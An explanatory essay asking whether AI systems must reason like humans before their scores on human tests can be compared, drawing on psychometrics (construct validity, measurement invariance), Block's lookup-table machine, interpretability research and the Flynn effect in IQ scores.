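# Must AI systems think like humans before their test scores can be compared with ours?

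## What a test score tells us about a person

A psychological or educational test is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Schools, employers, clinics and licensing authorities rely on such tests because a short sample of behaviour can support conclusions about things the test didn't cover. In recent years, AI researchers have also given these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) list many cases in *Position*, which argues against giving human tests to AI at all. For example, OpenAI published GPT-4's results on American admission exams such as the SAT and the GRE next to the distribution of human scores.

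People disagree about how much we can learn by comparing an AI system's test scores with ours. Some think the comparison means little unless the system reaches its answers in roughly the way people do. Others require only that the scores predict what the system will do. Both positions use terms from human testing, so this section starts with how a person's score gets its meaning.

### From film clips to crashes

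Anyone who wants a car licence in the United Kingdom must pass a two-part theory test. According to the government's page *Theory test*, the pass marks are 43 out of 50 on multiple-choice questions and 44 out of 75 on hazard perception. For hazard perception, candidates watch short clips from a driver's point of view and press a button when they notice trouble developing, such as pedestrians stepping into the road to get past a blocked footpath. Each hazard is an item, the testing term for a single question or task. Its scoring window opens when a skilled driver could first predict the trouble and closes once the trouble is obvious. A press in the first fifth of the window earns five points, and a press in the last fifth earns one.

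The licensing agency wants to use candidates' button presses to predict how they will drive, and the link between the two has to come from data on people. Part of that work is calibration, in which testers give the items to a sample from some population and estimate how hard each item is and what a given score means in that population. In *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) showed 18 computer-generated hazards to 105 drivers with at least ten years on the road and to 73 learners. They scored each hazard from 0 to 100, according to how much of the response window remained at the first press. Experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and learners 48.3. Almost equal shares of the two groups pressed within the window (86% and 84%), so the gap came mostly from how early they pressed. Experienced drivers averaged about 82 on the easiest hazard and 32 on the hardest.

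The learners did better on two of the 18 hazards. Helman and colleagues speculate that learners recognised an unusual combination of elements in one of them from their training materials. The reversal could also be due to chance in a sample this size. But if the speculation is right, some learners pressed the right button at the right moment for a reason that has little to do with spotting hazards on the road.

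None of this yet concerns crashes. They are rare even among new drivers, so a study that links them to test scores typically needs thousands of people and at least six months to a year of follow-up. Researchers have done such studies for the older British clips, but not for the computer-generated ones. The Australian state of Queensland introduced its own video test in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash*, found that drivers who failed it were 25% more likely than those who passed to have a crash while driving in the following year (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%), after allowing for age, sex and how much people drove. This modest link is strong enough to inform a licensing rule for a whole state, but it is weak evidence about any one driver.

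### Criterion and construct

In this example, crash involvement is the criterion, the outside outcome that testers want the score to predict. The test's predictive validity is how well the score predicts that outcome. When testers collect both measures at about the same time, as Helman and colleagues did with driving experience, the term is concurrent validity. Someone who cares only about the criterion does not need a view about what goes on in the test-taker. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the case of an employer who uses a test with wooden blocks and does not care whether workers can arrange blocks, so long as the score predicts something about the job.

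Most test users want to say more than that. They say that a candidate has good hazard perception, reasons well, or is extraverted. Hazard perception, reasoning ability and extraversion are constructs, which are traits or abilities that testers suppose people have to some degree and show in their answers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a particular construct.

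Cronbach and Meehl show the difference with an invented test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the report needs only the coefficient and a description of the sample. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because other explanations are possible. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over exams. But X also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. The positive correlations fit anxiety, and the near-zero ones count against ambition. No single correlation is enough to justify interpreting X as a measure of anxiety. The interpretation depends on a set of relations that theory predicts and data support,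 which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

They argue that this extra burden is worthwhile because people who use tests in practice keep having to predict in new situations. A counsellor may face a question for which nobody has computed the correlation with test X, and can answer it only from general knowledge about anxious people. A construct lets the counsellor use a score to make predictions beyond the criteria that researchers have already checked.

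Evidence for a construct can also come from watching people work, and this is now called response process evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines it as evidence that the process producing the answers matches the one assumed by the intended interpretation of the score. If pupils do badly on a mathematics paper because they misread the questions, their low marks don't show that they are weak at mathematics. Cronbach and Meehl cite a US Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

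Theorists disagree about what construct validity requires. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. For Cronbach and Meehl, the measurements must stand in the relations that the nomological network specifies. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether evidence warrants the particular interpretation and use that someone makes of a score. Denny Borsboom's account is the most demanding, because it requires that the attribute exist in the test-taker and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A tester who accepts Borsboom's account needs to know something about what happens inside the test-taker, which the other two accounts do not strictly require.

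### The measurement model

Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests, write the relation between a construct and an answer as an equation. In its simplest, linear form:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on item i. The latent variable ξ (xi) is the unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain why answers to different items are correlated; in the driving test, it would be hazard perception skill. Let ξ be 0 for the average person and 1 for someone one standard deviation above average. The intercept αᵢ is then the average person's expected score on item i, so a hard item has a low intercept. The factor loading λᵢ is the number of points that one extra unit of ξ adds. The error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, such as a momentary distraction.

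Testers can't observe ξ, so they infer it from the answers. If the errors are unrelated to ξ and to one another, two items can covary only because both depend on ξ. With ξ scaled as above, their covariance equals the product of their loadings. Suppose three hazard clips have covariances of 80 (clips 1 and 2), 48 (clips 1 and 3) and 60 (clips 2 and 3). Then the square of the first loading is 80 × 48 / 60 = 64, so the first loading is 8 and the other two are 10 and 6. Factor analysis estimates loadings in this way for many items at once. The linear form is a simplification, and testers use a curved version for items that are simply right or wrong, but the reasoning is the same.

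These estimates describe the population that supplied the sample. Whether they also hold for another group is the question of measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the condition, which he credits to an earlier paper by Gideon Mellenbergh, as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all possible values, where F is a probability distribution, x the item scores, w the level of the latent variable (the ξ above) and v the group. In words: among people with the same level of the ability, the distribution of answers is the same whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in how much of the ability they have. What invariance rules out is that group membership shifts the answers by some other route.

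An invented example shows what happens when one intercept breaks the rule. The three clips have loadings of 8, 10 and 6, and clip 3 depends on a road sign found only in Britain. Group A learned to drive in Britain and group B learned abroad. Everyone in both groups has the same skill, ξ = 1.

| Item | Loading (both groups) | Intercept, A | Intercept, B | Expected score, A | Expected score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
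| Clip 1 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Clip 2 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Clip 3 | 6 | 40 | 25 | 46 | 31 |
| Average | 8 | 50 | 45 | 58 | 53 |

Equally skilled drivers in the two groups score five points apart. An examiner who calibrated the test on group A would convert B's average of 53 into a skill of (53 − 50) / 8 = 0.375, when the true value is 1. Psychometricians call the problem with clip 3 differential item functioning. It is easy to miss because better drivers in group B still score higher, by as much as in group A, and the score may predict crashes among B drivers well. The error appears only when someone compares a B score with an A score, or applies A's conversion rule to B.

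Unequal loadings cause a different problem, because they make the gap between the groups depend on how skilled the drivers are. If clip 2 had a loading of 2 in group B, for example, skill would barely affect that group's scores on the clip. Equal error variances also matter when a pass mark decides who gets in. Meredith points out that if scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified people have different chances of selection.

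His definition applies only to subgroups of a parent population for which measuring this ability with this test is already "deemed appropriate". British and foreign-trained drivers are both plausibly subgroups of human drivers. Before the definition can be applied to a computer program, someone has to argue that the program and humans belong to a common population, or at least that ξ refers to something in the program.

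### Same answers, same procedure, same parts

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers how those steps are physically carried out.

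Two test-takers can be alike in three ways, one for each of Marr's levels. They may give the same answers, follow the same procedure, or consist of the same kind of parts. The first is how *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, reads Marr's computational level, though Marr also included the reasons why those are the right answers to compute. The last two don't always go together. A child who adds a column of figures from right to left and carries the tens may be following the same procedure as a cash register, with no parts in common. Two learner drivers both have human brains, but in a hazard perception test one may watch the road for hazards while the other remembers the video clip.

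"Mechanism" here means the steps and representations that lead from question to answer. Requiring a machine to work like a person before comparing their scores therefore doesn't mean requiring it to have neurons.

Procedure matters to a tester because a test contains only a few items. If two systems gave the same answers to every possible question, a difference in procedure wouldn't affect any prediction about their answers. But two systems that match on forty items may not match on the rest, and different procedures tend to give different answers somewhere. Ku and colleagues report an example from work by Thomas McCoy and others on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in the text it had learned from. We can safely expect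 a person who counts thirty letters correctly to manage twenty-nine as well, but that expectation depends on how people count.

### Three claims in one comparison

Suppose a driving program scores 60 out of 75 on the British hazard clips. Someone who says it "beat most learners" may mean any of three things.

The score claim is that this system got more items right, or more points, than most people did. To support it, the system and a decent sample of learners must be tested on the same clips and scored by the same rule. The claim covers only those clips on that day, and it would still be true if the program had memorized the clips and the best moment to press in each.

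The ability claim is that the system has what the test measures in people, here the skill of seeing hazards coming. A program with stored clips lacks this skill, whatever its score. The claim requires construct validity, and the evidence that supports the claim for learners does not automatically apply to a program. Lin makes the general point that changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

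The prediction claim is that the system will do what people with that score do, for instance crash less often than people who fail. This is a human-calibrated inference, because the rule linking scores to crashes comes from human drivers. The rule depends on many traits that hardly vary among human candidates. Nearly all of them, for example, will recognize a cyclist tomorrow as reliably as they did today. A program might notice hazards early in every clip and still crash because low sun blinds its camera, a weakness that no human crash record would reveal. So the ability claim can be true while the prediction claim is false. The reverse can also happen, as with the employer's blocks, where a score predicts the outcome and nobody knows why.

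An agency could also predict driving programs' crash rates without using human scores. It could test a few hundred programs, record their crashes and fit a new line from score to crash rate. If the line also predicted the crash rates of other programs, the test would have predictive validity for programs.

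## Two arguments: similar mechanisms are required, or prediction is enough

Anyone can check that a driving program scored 60 out of 75 on the hazard clips. Researchers disagree about whether the program therefore has the skill the clips measure in people, and whether it will drive the way people with that score drive. Some think neither conclusion is safe unless the program works in roughly the way people do. Others reply that testers have never had more than a good record of predictions to rely on, even for people.

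### The case for similar mechanisms

Here is the argument for the first view, with its steps numbered:

1. A test contains a small sample of the tasks that its users care about.
2. Testers get from the sample to untested tasks by relying on regularities in how people work. Someone who can count thirty letters, for example, can also count twenty-nine.
3. A system built differently need not share those regularities.
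4. So a score on a human test is a poor guide to what such a system will do on untested tasks, unless there is evidence that it works in a similar way.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook because the regularities are familiar. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a test is valid only if certain background assumptions about the people who take it are true. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. When a child passes a theory of mind test, psychologists assume that the child reasoned in a way that carries over to other situations. A language model might give the same answers by interpolating between similar stories in its training text, in which case the assumption would be false even if every answer were right.

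In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) uses this point to argue that the tests psychologists give to children can be valid for them while a machine that passes remains suspect. We then don't have to choose between crediting the model with theory of mind and admitting that the tests never measured it. The difference is justified because we know other things about children, such as that they manage with far less input than a language model. In daily life, too, we judge behaviour by its source. It is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a motion detector that plays a recording of the same words.

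Support for premise 3 comes from a debate about whether psychologists could run their experiments on language models instead of people. In *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Lin (2025) separates functional equivalence, where the outputs match, from mechanistic equivalence, where the processes match, and lists inferring the second from the first as one of the six fallacies. An earlier draft, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (2024), compares digital and mechanical clocks, which show the same time by different means. It also warns that the probability a model assigns to its next word may not be the same thing as the confidence a person reports.

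The conclusion goes further than the premises. Premises 1 to 3 show that we can't predict what the system will do from the human record alone, but they don't show that only evidence about mechanisms could fill the gap. Someone could try the system on many more tasks and see whether the human regularities hold. To exclude that option, the argument needs an extra premise, that behaviour alone can never show whether they hold. Most of the disagreement is about whether this premise is true.

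### The machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument that behaviour can mislead in this way comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He develops this into the best behavioural definition of intelligence he can find, which is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He then describes a machine that meets the definition but has no intelligence.

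Suppose a conversation lasts at most an hour. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time. A huge team of programmers goes through them and stores in a machine every one in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

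The machine has a sensible reply to everything the judge could type, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is a brilliant player.

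Nobody could build this machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of about 100 sentences then gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process.

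The machine in this example never fails within the hour, so someone who predicted sensible replies to untested remarks would be right every time. The machine is therefore a problem for the ability claim but not for the prediction claim.

Predictions from test scores can fail when a system relies on a table of stored answers too small to cover every question. Ullman imagines a machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it never learned a general way to multiply. Memorizing is an easy way to handle the 100 ordered pairs of single digits, but a poor way to handle the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Because real memory is limited, a system that depends on stored answers will have gaps, and it can fail when new questions fall into them.

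### How similar is similar enough?

The argument for similar mechanisms has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, we may compare scores only if the system uses the same steps and representations as people, at least on the tasks in question. The weak form excludes only mechanisms that produce good answers without the ability being tested, such as a table of stored answers.

Block holds only the weak form. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Human and Martian psychologists then discover that the two kinds of mind work very differently, as if two engineers had designed them and made different choices at every stage. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. Ullman likewise expects that machines could in principle have any human mental ability.

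Lin is closer to the strong form, but for research that uses models to explain people. Psychologists doing this research need a model to work the way people do, because they are trying to find out how people work. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a job doesn't need that similarity.

The weak form may be enough for the ability claim. A prediction calibrated on humans needs more, because a general method can still have weaknesses that humans don't have, such as the camera's failure in low sun.

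### The case for prediction

The opposing argument also starts from human testing:

1. People relied on tests long before anyone knew what mechanisms produced the answers.
2. What justified their predictions was a record that people with higher scores had gone on to do better on the criterion.
3. Researchers can collect the same kind of record for AI systems.
4. A further demand for human-like methods confuses being competent with being human.
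5. So where scores have predicted well for AI systems, nobody needs evidence of similar mechanisms.

The Queensland driving test illustrates the first two premises. The link between failing it and crashing would hold even if every theory of how drivers notice hazards were wrong. Researchers also tend to learn about mechanisms slowly. Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists began to suspect in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory. It took decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct, and psychologists kept giving memory tests during that time.

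The main source for premise 4 is Millière and Rathkopf (2026), *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the bias of treating a difference between a model's strategy and a human's as evidence in itself that the model's solution isn't general, even when the model matches or beats the average person. They summarize the bias as "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds." They define competence without reference to people, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. By that definition, a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, whether or not people use the same algorithm.

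They also object to a double standard. When a knowledgeable student does badly in an exam, we consider whether nerves or some irrelevant difficulty in the task got in the way. When a model does badly, researchers more often conclude that it lacks the ability.

Humans are our only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text, so one might argue that human thinking is the natural yardstick. In a preprint of the same paper, Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for research but not as a condition that every system must meet. If the definition of an ability included facts about how brains physically carry it out, silicon computers would be ruled out by definition, when the question ought to be settled by experiment.

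But they don't defend premise 5. The preprint denies that a giant lookup table of sums would be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new cases. Both versions recommend studying what happens inside models alongside their behaviour. This position is very close to the weak form of the first argument, which also excludes lookup tables and allows methods that humans don't use. The serious disagreement is between people who insist on human-like steps and people who would accept any score that predicts.

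### What a look inside can show

Anyone who demands evidence of similar mechanisms has to say where it will come from. For neural networks, much of it comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal parts of a network produce its behaviour. A common tool is the probe, a small separate program that learns to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's internal activity.

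A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond still doesn't represent the word.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a more general worry about research that looks for beliefs in language models by searching for internal states that meet a list of conditions, such as being mostly accurate and helping to guide the output. Other states can meet the same conditions. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it. The lawyer would make the same speeches in court either way, but might act differently elsewhere, because acceptance changes with what is at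 stake, whereas belief follows the evidence. Researchers therefore have to watch behaviour in several settings to distinguish the two, and Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to replace this.

They take two examples from a well-known critique of neuroscience by John Krakauer and others. The first is that a scientist who examined only an ostrich feather would never arrive at the idea of flight. The second concerns weakly electric fish, which locate objects in the dark with an electric field and adjust their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish catch prey that whole-body signals were mainly communication, while prey produced narrow, local ones. Local signals then led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

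This weakens the extra premise the first argument needs. If researchers need behaviour to know what mechanism they have found, evidence about mechanisms can't simply replace behavioural evidence where that is insufficient. But this doesn't show that a single exam is enough. Friedman and Duede would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains, most of which an exam usually holds fixed.

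### A statistical middle position

Sühr and colleagues begin their case against using human tests on AI with the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number doesn't mean what it would for a person. Nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot is dead. Sühr and colleagues think people make the mistake of interpreting a language model's scores as they would a person's when they treat its results on human tests as measures of intelligence or personality.

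They argue that testers must show measurement invariance between people and models, for example by estimating loadings and intercepts separately for each group and comparing them. This requires neither a look inside the model nor a record of predictions. In their example, a questionnaire item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4.

This check uses only answers, so two systems with different mechanisms could both pass it. It is also stricter than prediction, because the invented clip with the British road sign would fail it no matter how well the clip predicted crashes within each group.

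Matching averages also do not show that two groups share a trait. On a five-point personality scale, human averages are often near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question also lands near the middle, because some questions are worded in reverse and scored the opposite way. Sühr and colleagues borrow Paul Meehl's principle that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger". A result gives a theory little support if it would probably have come out the same way had the theory been false.

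The first difficulty with the proposal is that testing invariance means comparing populations, and it isn't clear what the population of language models is. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals. Some researchers instead run one model many times and treat each run as a person. Sühr and colleagues did this with 100 runs in their example, though they concede that the practice is disputable. Runs of one model differ because the program picks its words partly at random, whereas people differ because of their genes and their lives. Loadings estimated from such runs may tell us little about how one model differs from another.

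Even if someone showed invariance, it wouldn't be enough. The robot has no pulse, and comparing item statistics doesn't directly address that problem. Sühr and colleagues say that a human construct might fail to transfer to models even if the item statistics looked alike. So they treat invariance as necessary for comparing scores, and something else has to show that the construct applies.

They also describe an "alternative view" that they credit to Moritz Hardt. On this view, benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for AI systems, have driven progress because researchers may use any method that improves the score. The resulting rankings often hold up elsewhere. For example, when researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. The argument for prediction depends on this kind of record, which researchers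 obtained without studying mechanisms.

Sühr and colleagues accept prediction as a reason to rank models by benchmark, but not as a reason to compare models with people, because the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People haven't learned from that data, so a model that beats them on one test might lose to them on a similar one. I think this shows only that the evidence for ranking models doesn't include people, not that models and people can never be compared.

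### Three theories of validity

Which position looks right depends partly on what one takes validity to be, and Freiesleben's comparison of three theories helps to show why.

Borsboom's theory favours the argument from mechanisms, because it requires a real attribute that causes the scores. For a model, someone would have to show that its reasoning ability exists and that changes in this ability change the score. But the theory doesn't require the cause to work as it does in people, so it lends little support to the strong form of the argument. Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom's definition and see one advantage in applying it to machines, which is that researchers can alter a model's parameters or training data and run the test again. They can't do this with a person.

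Messick and Kane's theory fits the argument from prediction best, because it requires a separate justification for each use of a score. If a hospital uses a score only to predict how often a program will misread X-rays, a good record of such predictions is enough. The hospital needs further evidence only if it also claims that the program understands anatomy.

Cronbach and Meehl's theory is closest to the statistical middle position, since it relies on a pattern of relations among measurements. But their nomological network describes how a trait relates to other traits and outcomes, while invariance concerns how test items relate to the trait in different groups.

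Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's theory for language models. Borsboom's theory requires too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Freiesleben thinks reserving words like "reasoning" for humans would discard a useful way to describe and predict what models do. Messick and Kane's theory requires too little. It gives little help in saying what reasoning is, and Kane himself thought theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

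For example, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities, treats reasoning as a broad ability that shows up in tasks such as continuing a number sequence and that correlates with working memory. Freiesleben would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check the score's correlations across many models. It should correlate with working memory and be roughly unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

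Borsboom objects to this approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce the expected correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary step. If none exists, the correlations still partly justify describing models in psychological terms.

Correlations among AI benchmarks alone would be weak evidence. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on other intelligence benchmarks. Perhaps all of these scores rise just because more computing was used in training. The check against emotional intelligence could help here, since more computing might raise that score too.

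A harder problem arises if the network that defines a construct in humans needs revising. Freiesleben accepts that it might, and says that revising it changes the meaning of the construct. But then a model's reasoning score and a person's would no longer measure the same thing. Researchers could still use the revised construct to compare models with one another, but they would no longer have a basis for comparing those scores with human ones.

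### People we have never looked inside

The argument from mechanisms may be too strong. If scores meant nothing without evidence of the mechanisms behind them, we would have to abandon much of human testing. Examiners have never inspected how candidates' minds produce their answers, and a candidate who remembers an answer from a practice paper gets the same mark as one who works it out.

Defenders of the argument can reply that we have good reasons to expect people's minds to work alike. Millière and Buckner mention that theory of mind appears early in childhood, concerns agents in particular, and can vary independently of general intelligence. Block considers the objection that people might also converse by retrieving stored conversations. He answers that common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology both count heavily against this.

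These are good reasons, but they are about people in general. Much of the evidence behind them is behavioural, and nobody collects it separately for each candidate. If such indirect evidence is good enough for a stranger who sits an exam, it seems arbitrary to reject it in principle for a machine. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the argument when its defenders insist on direct evidence. The weak form avoids this problem because examiners already apply it to people when they write new questions so that candidates can't pass by memorising old answers.

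Premise 3 still matters because humans have a long record of test results, while a new model may differ in design or training from every system in the existing records. Testers therefore have a reason to run more checks, internal or behavioural, before trusting a new model's score. Assuming that people work alike can also be wrong, especially when testers give a test to a group they left out when calibrating it.

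### Outside the checked range

The argument from prediction also has a weakness, because a record on one kind of case may not predict performance on another. Suppose a program answers 100 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, without a mistake. If it failed on 3% of the pool, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing that (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so its failure rate on the pool is probably below 3%. The calculation doesn't apply to questions from a different pool. For instance, a perfect record on single-digit multiplication doesn't show whether the program can calculate 213 × 261.

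Researchers often take this step informally. *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about using models in place of survey respondents, describes papers that reproduce some human results with a model and then argue that models could approximate human behaviour across the whole domain. Lin's draft points out that earlier agreement between models and people doesn't guarantee agreement now, because people's attitudes change after a model's training ends. Even the stable rankings of image-recognition models have limits. Sühr and colleagues cite studies in which performance on an original test set was unrelated, or inversely related, to performance on a changed one.

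A supporter of prediction can respond by testing the program on larger numbers, then on word problems, and by continuing to test it as the program and its tasks change. This is sensible and may be all that a licensing agency needs. But these tests don't predict how the program will handle the first case of a new kind, and sometimes a failure there is the one people most want to avoid.

Knowledge of mechanisms can help predict how a system will do on untested problems. If researchers found that a program used a general method of multiplication, they would have reason to expect it to answer 213 × 261 correctly before anyone tried it. The method wouldn't have to be the one children learn at school. Cronbach and Meehl argued similarly that constructs let a counsellor make predictions that nobody has yet checked.

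Such predictions can still fail if something else in the system interferes. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks trained to do addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Even after a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorized earlier still made some of its results wrong until further training removed the memorization. Someone who knew only about the general method would have wrongly predicted that the network would get those answers right.

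## Intelligence tests across generations and in autistic people

Testers who give many people the same test assume that those people's minds work alike. This assumption has caused problems for intelligence researchers in two cases. People born decades apart got very different scores on the same tests, and autistic people's scores differed between two tests that usually give similar results.

### Rising scores

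An IQ score shows how well a person did relative to a calibration sample of people the same age. The test's publisher sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, and periodically recalibrates the test with a new sample. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist, showed that people who took both an old and a new version of a test tended to score higher on the old one, because the newer samples had performed better than the older ones. He also found that later generations did better than earlier ones on unchanged tests. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

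*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries. Full IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and by 0.21 on tests of crystallized intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge. The gains have slowed in recent decades. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a paper on young Danish men, cites a synthesis that found declines in 13 countries.

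At 0.41 points a year, scores rise by about 20 points in fifty years. An average person of 1950 would have a fluid IQ of about 80 by the standards of 2000, lower than roughly nine people in ten. That is hard to reconcile with how people in 1950 managed their farms, offices and families. Oddly, the biggest gains also came on abstract puzzles, which psychologists had regarded as nearly unaffected by culture.

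Whether the scores changed in meaning also matters outside psychology. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) note in *To g or Not to g?* that IQ cutoffs help determine who is diagnosed with intellectual disability and who is eligible for the death penalty.

### Which equalities failed

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked whether intelligence tests had measurement invariance across cohorts who took the same test in different years. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever cohort they belong to. The researchers had new data from a Wechsler test taken by Dutch adults between 1967 and 1999, a Dutch aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a Dutch children's test from 1982 to 1993. They also reanalysed published data from Estonia and Denmark.

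They fitted one factor model to the cohorts and made it stricter in steps, checking at each step whether it still fitted. They first required only that the same subtests depend on the same latent variables, then added equal loadings, equal error variances and finally equal intercepts. The loadings were mostly equal across cohorts, and the poor fit came mainly from requiring equal intercepts. On some subtests, people from different cohorts got different scores at the same level of the latent variable, and the difference was the same for strong and weak test-takers.

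To see why this matters, take the measurement equation from the driving example and suppose that the loadings are equal in both cohorts. The average gain on subtest i then has two parts:

gainᵢ = (change in αᵢ) + λᵢ × (change in the average of ξ)

If the intercepts stay the same, the first part is zero and the gains must be proportional to the loadings. Suppose a test has three subtests with loadings of 2, 2 and 3, and average ability rises by half a standard deviation. The gains should be 1, 1 and 1.5 points. If the actual gains are 1, 3 and 1.5, no single rise in ability can produce all three, because a rise big enough to add 3 points to the second subtest would also add 3 to the first and 4.5 to the third. Dividing the total gain by the total loading (5.5 / 7) would then give a rise of 0.79 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

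The other two points on the second subtest had some other cause. Perhaps schools had started to teach that kind of puzzle, or people had become more willing to guess. The figure of 0.5 also assumes that the first and third subtests are the ones whose intercepts didn't move. The statistics can show that the three gains don't fit together, but not always which one is the odd one out.

So the Dutch, Estonian and Danish gains weren't simply gains in the latent variables, though some of the rise may still have been in ability. Giangrande and colleagues found evidence that both ability and other factors changed American children's scores. They analysed tests that 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, took between 1957 and 1999, and modelled each subtest score as depending on general ability, date of birth and test version. General ability rose by about 3.1 IQ points a decade. But on eight of the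 11 subtests, birth date or test version also affected scores separately from general ability. On Coding, a speed test with symbols, later-born children gained 3.25 IQ points a decade more than the rise in general ability predicted, and on Vocabulary they gained 3.25 points less than predicted. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the model, which had only one general factor, fitted the data poorly.

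Some psychologists call gains of this kind "hollow" because they don't follow general ability. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, arguing that iodine deficiency and head injuries also lower test scores in ways that don't exactly follow general ability, and nobody considers that damage unimportant. Their argument seems right, but it defends the gains as improvements in particular skills. It doesn't justify using a single IQ scale to say how much more intelligent one generation is than another.

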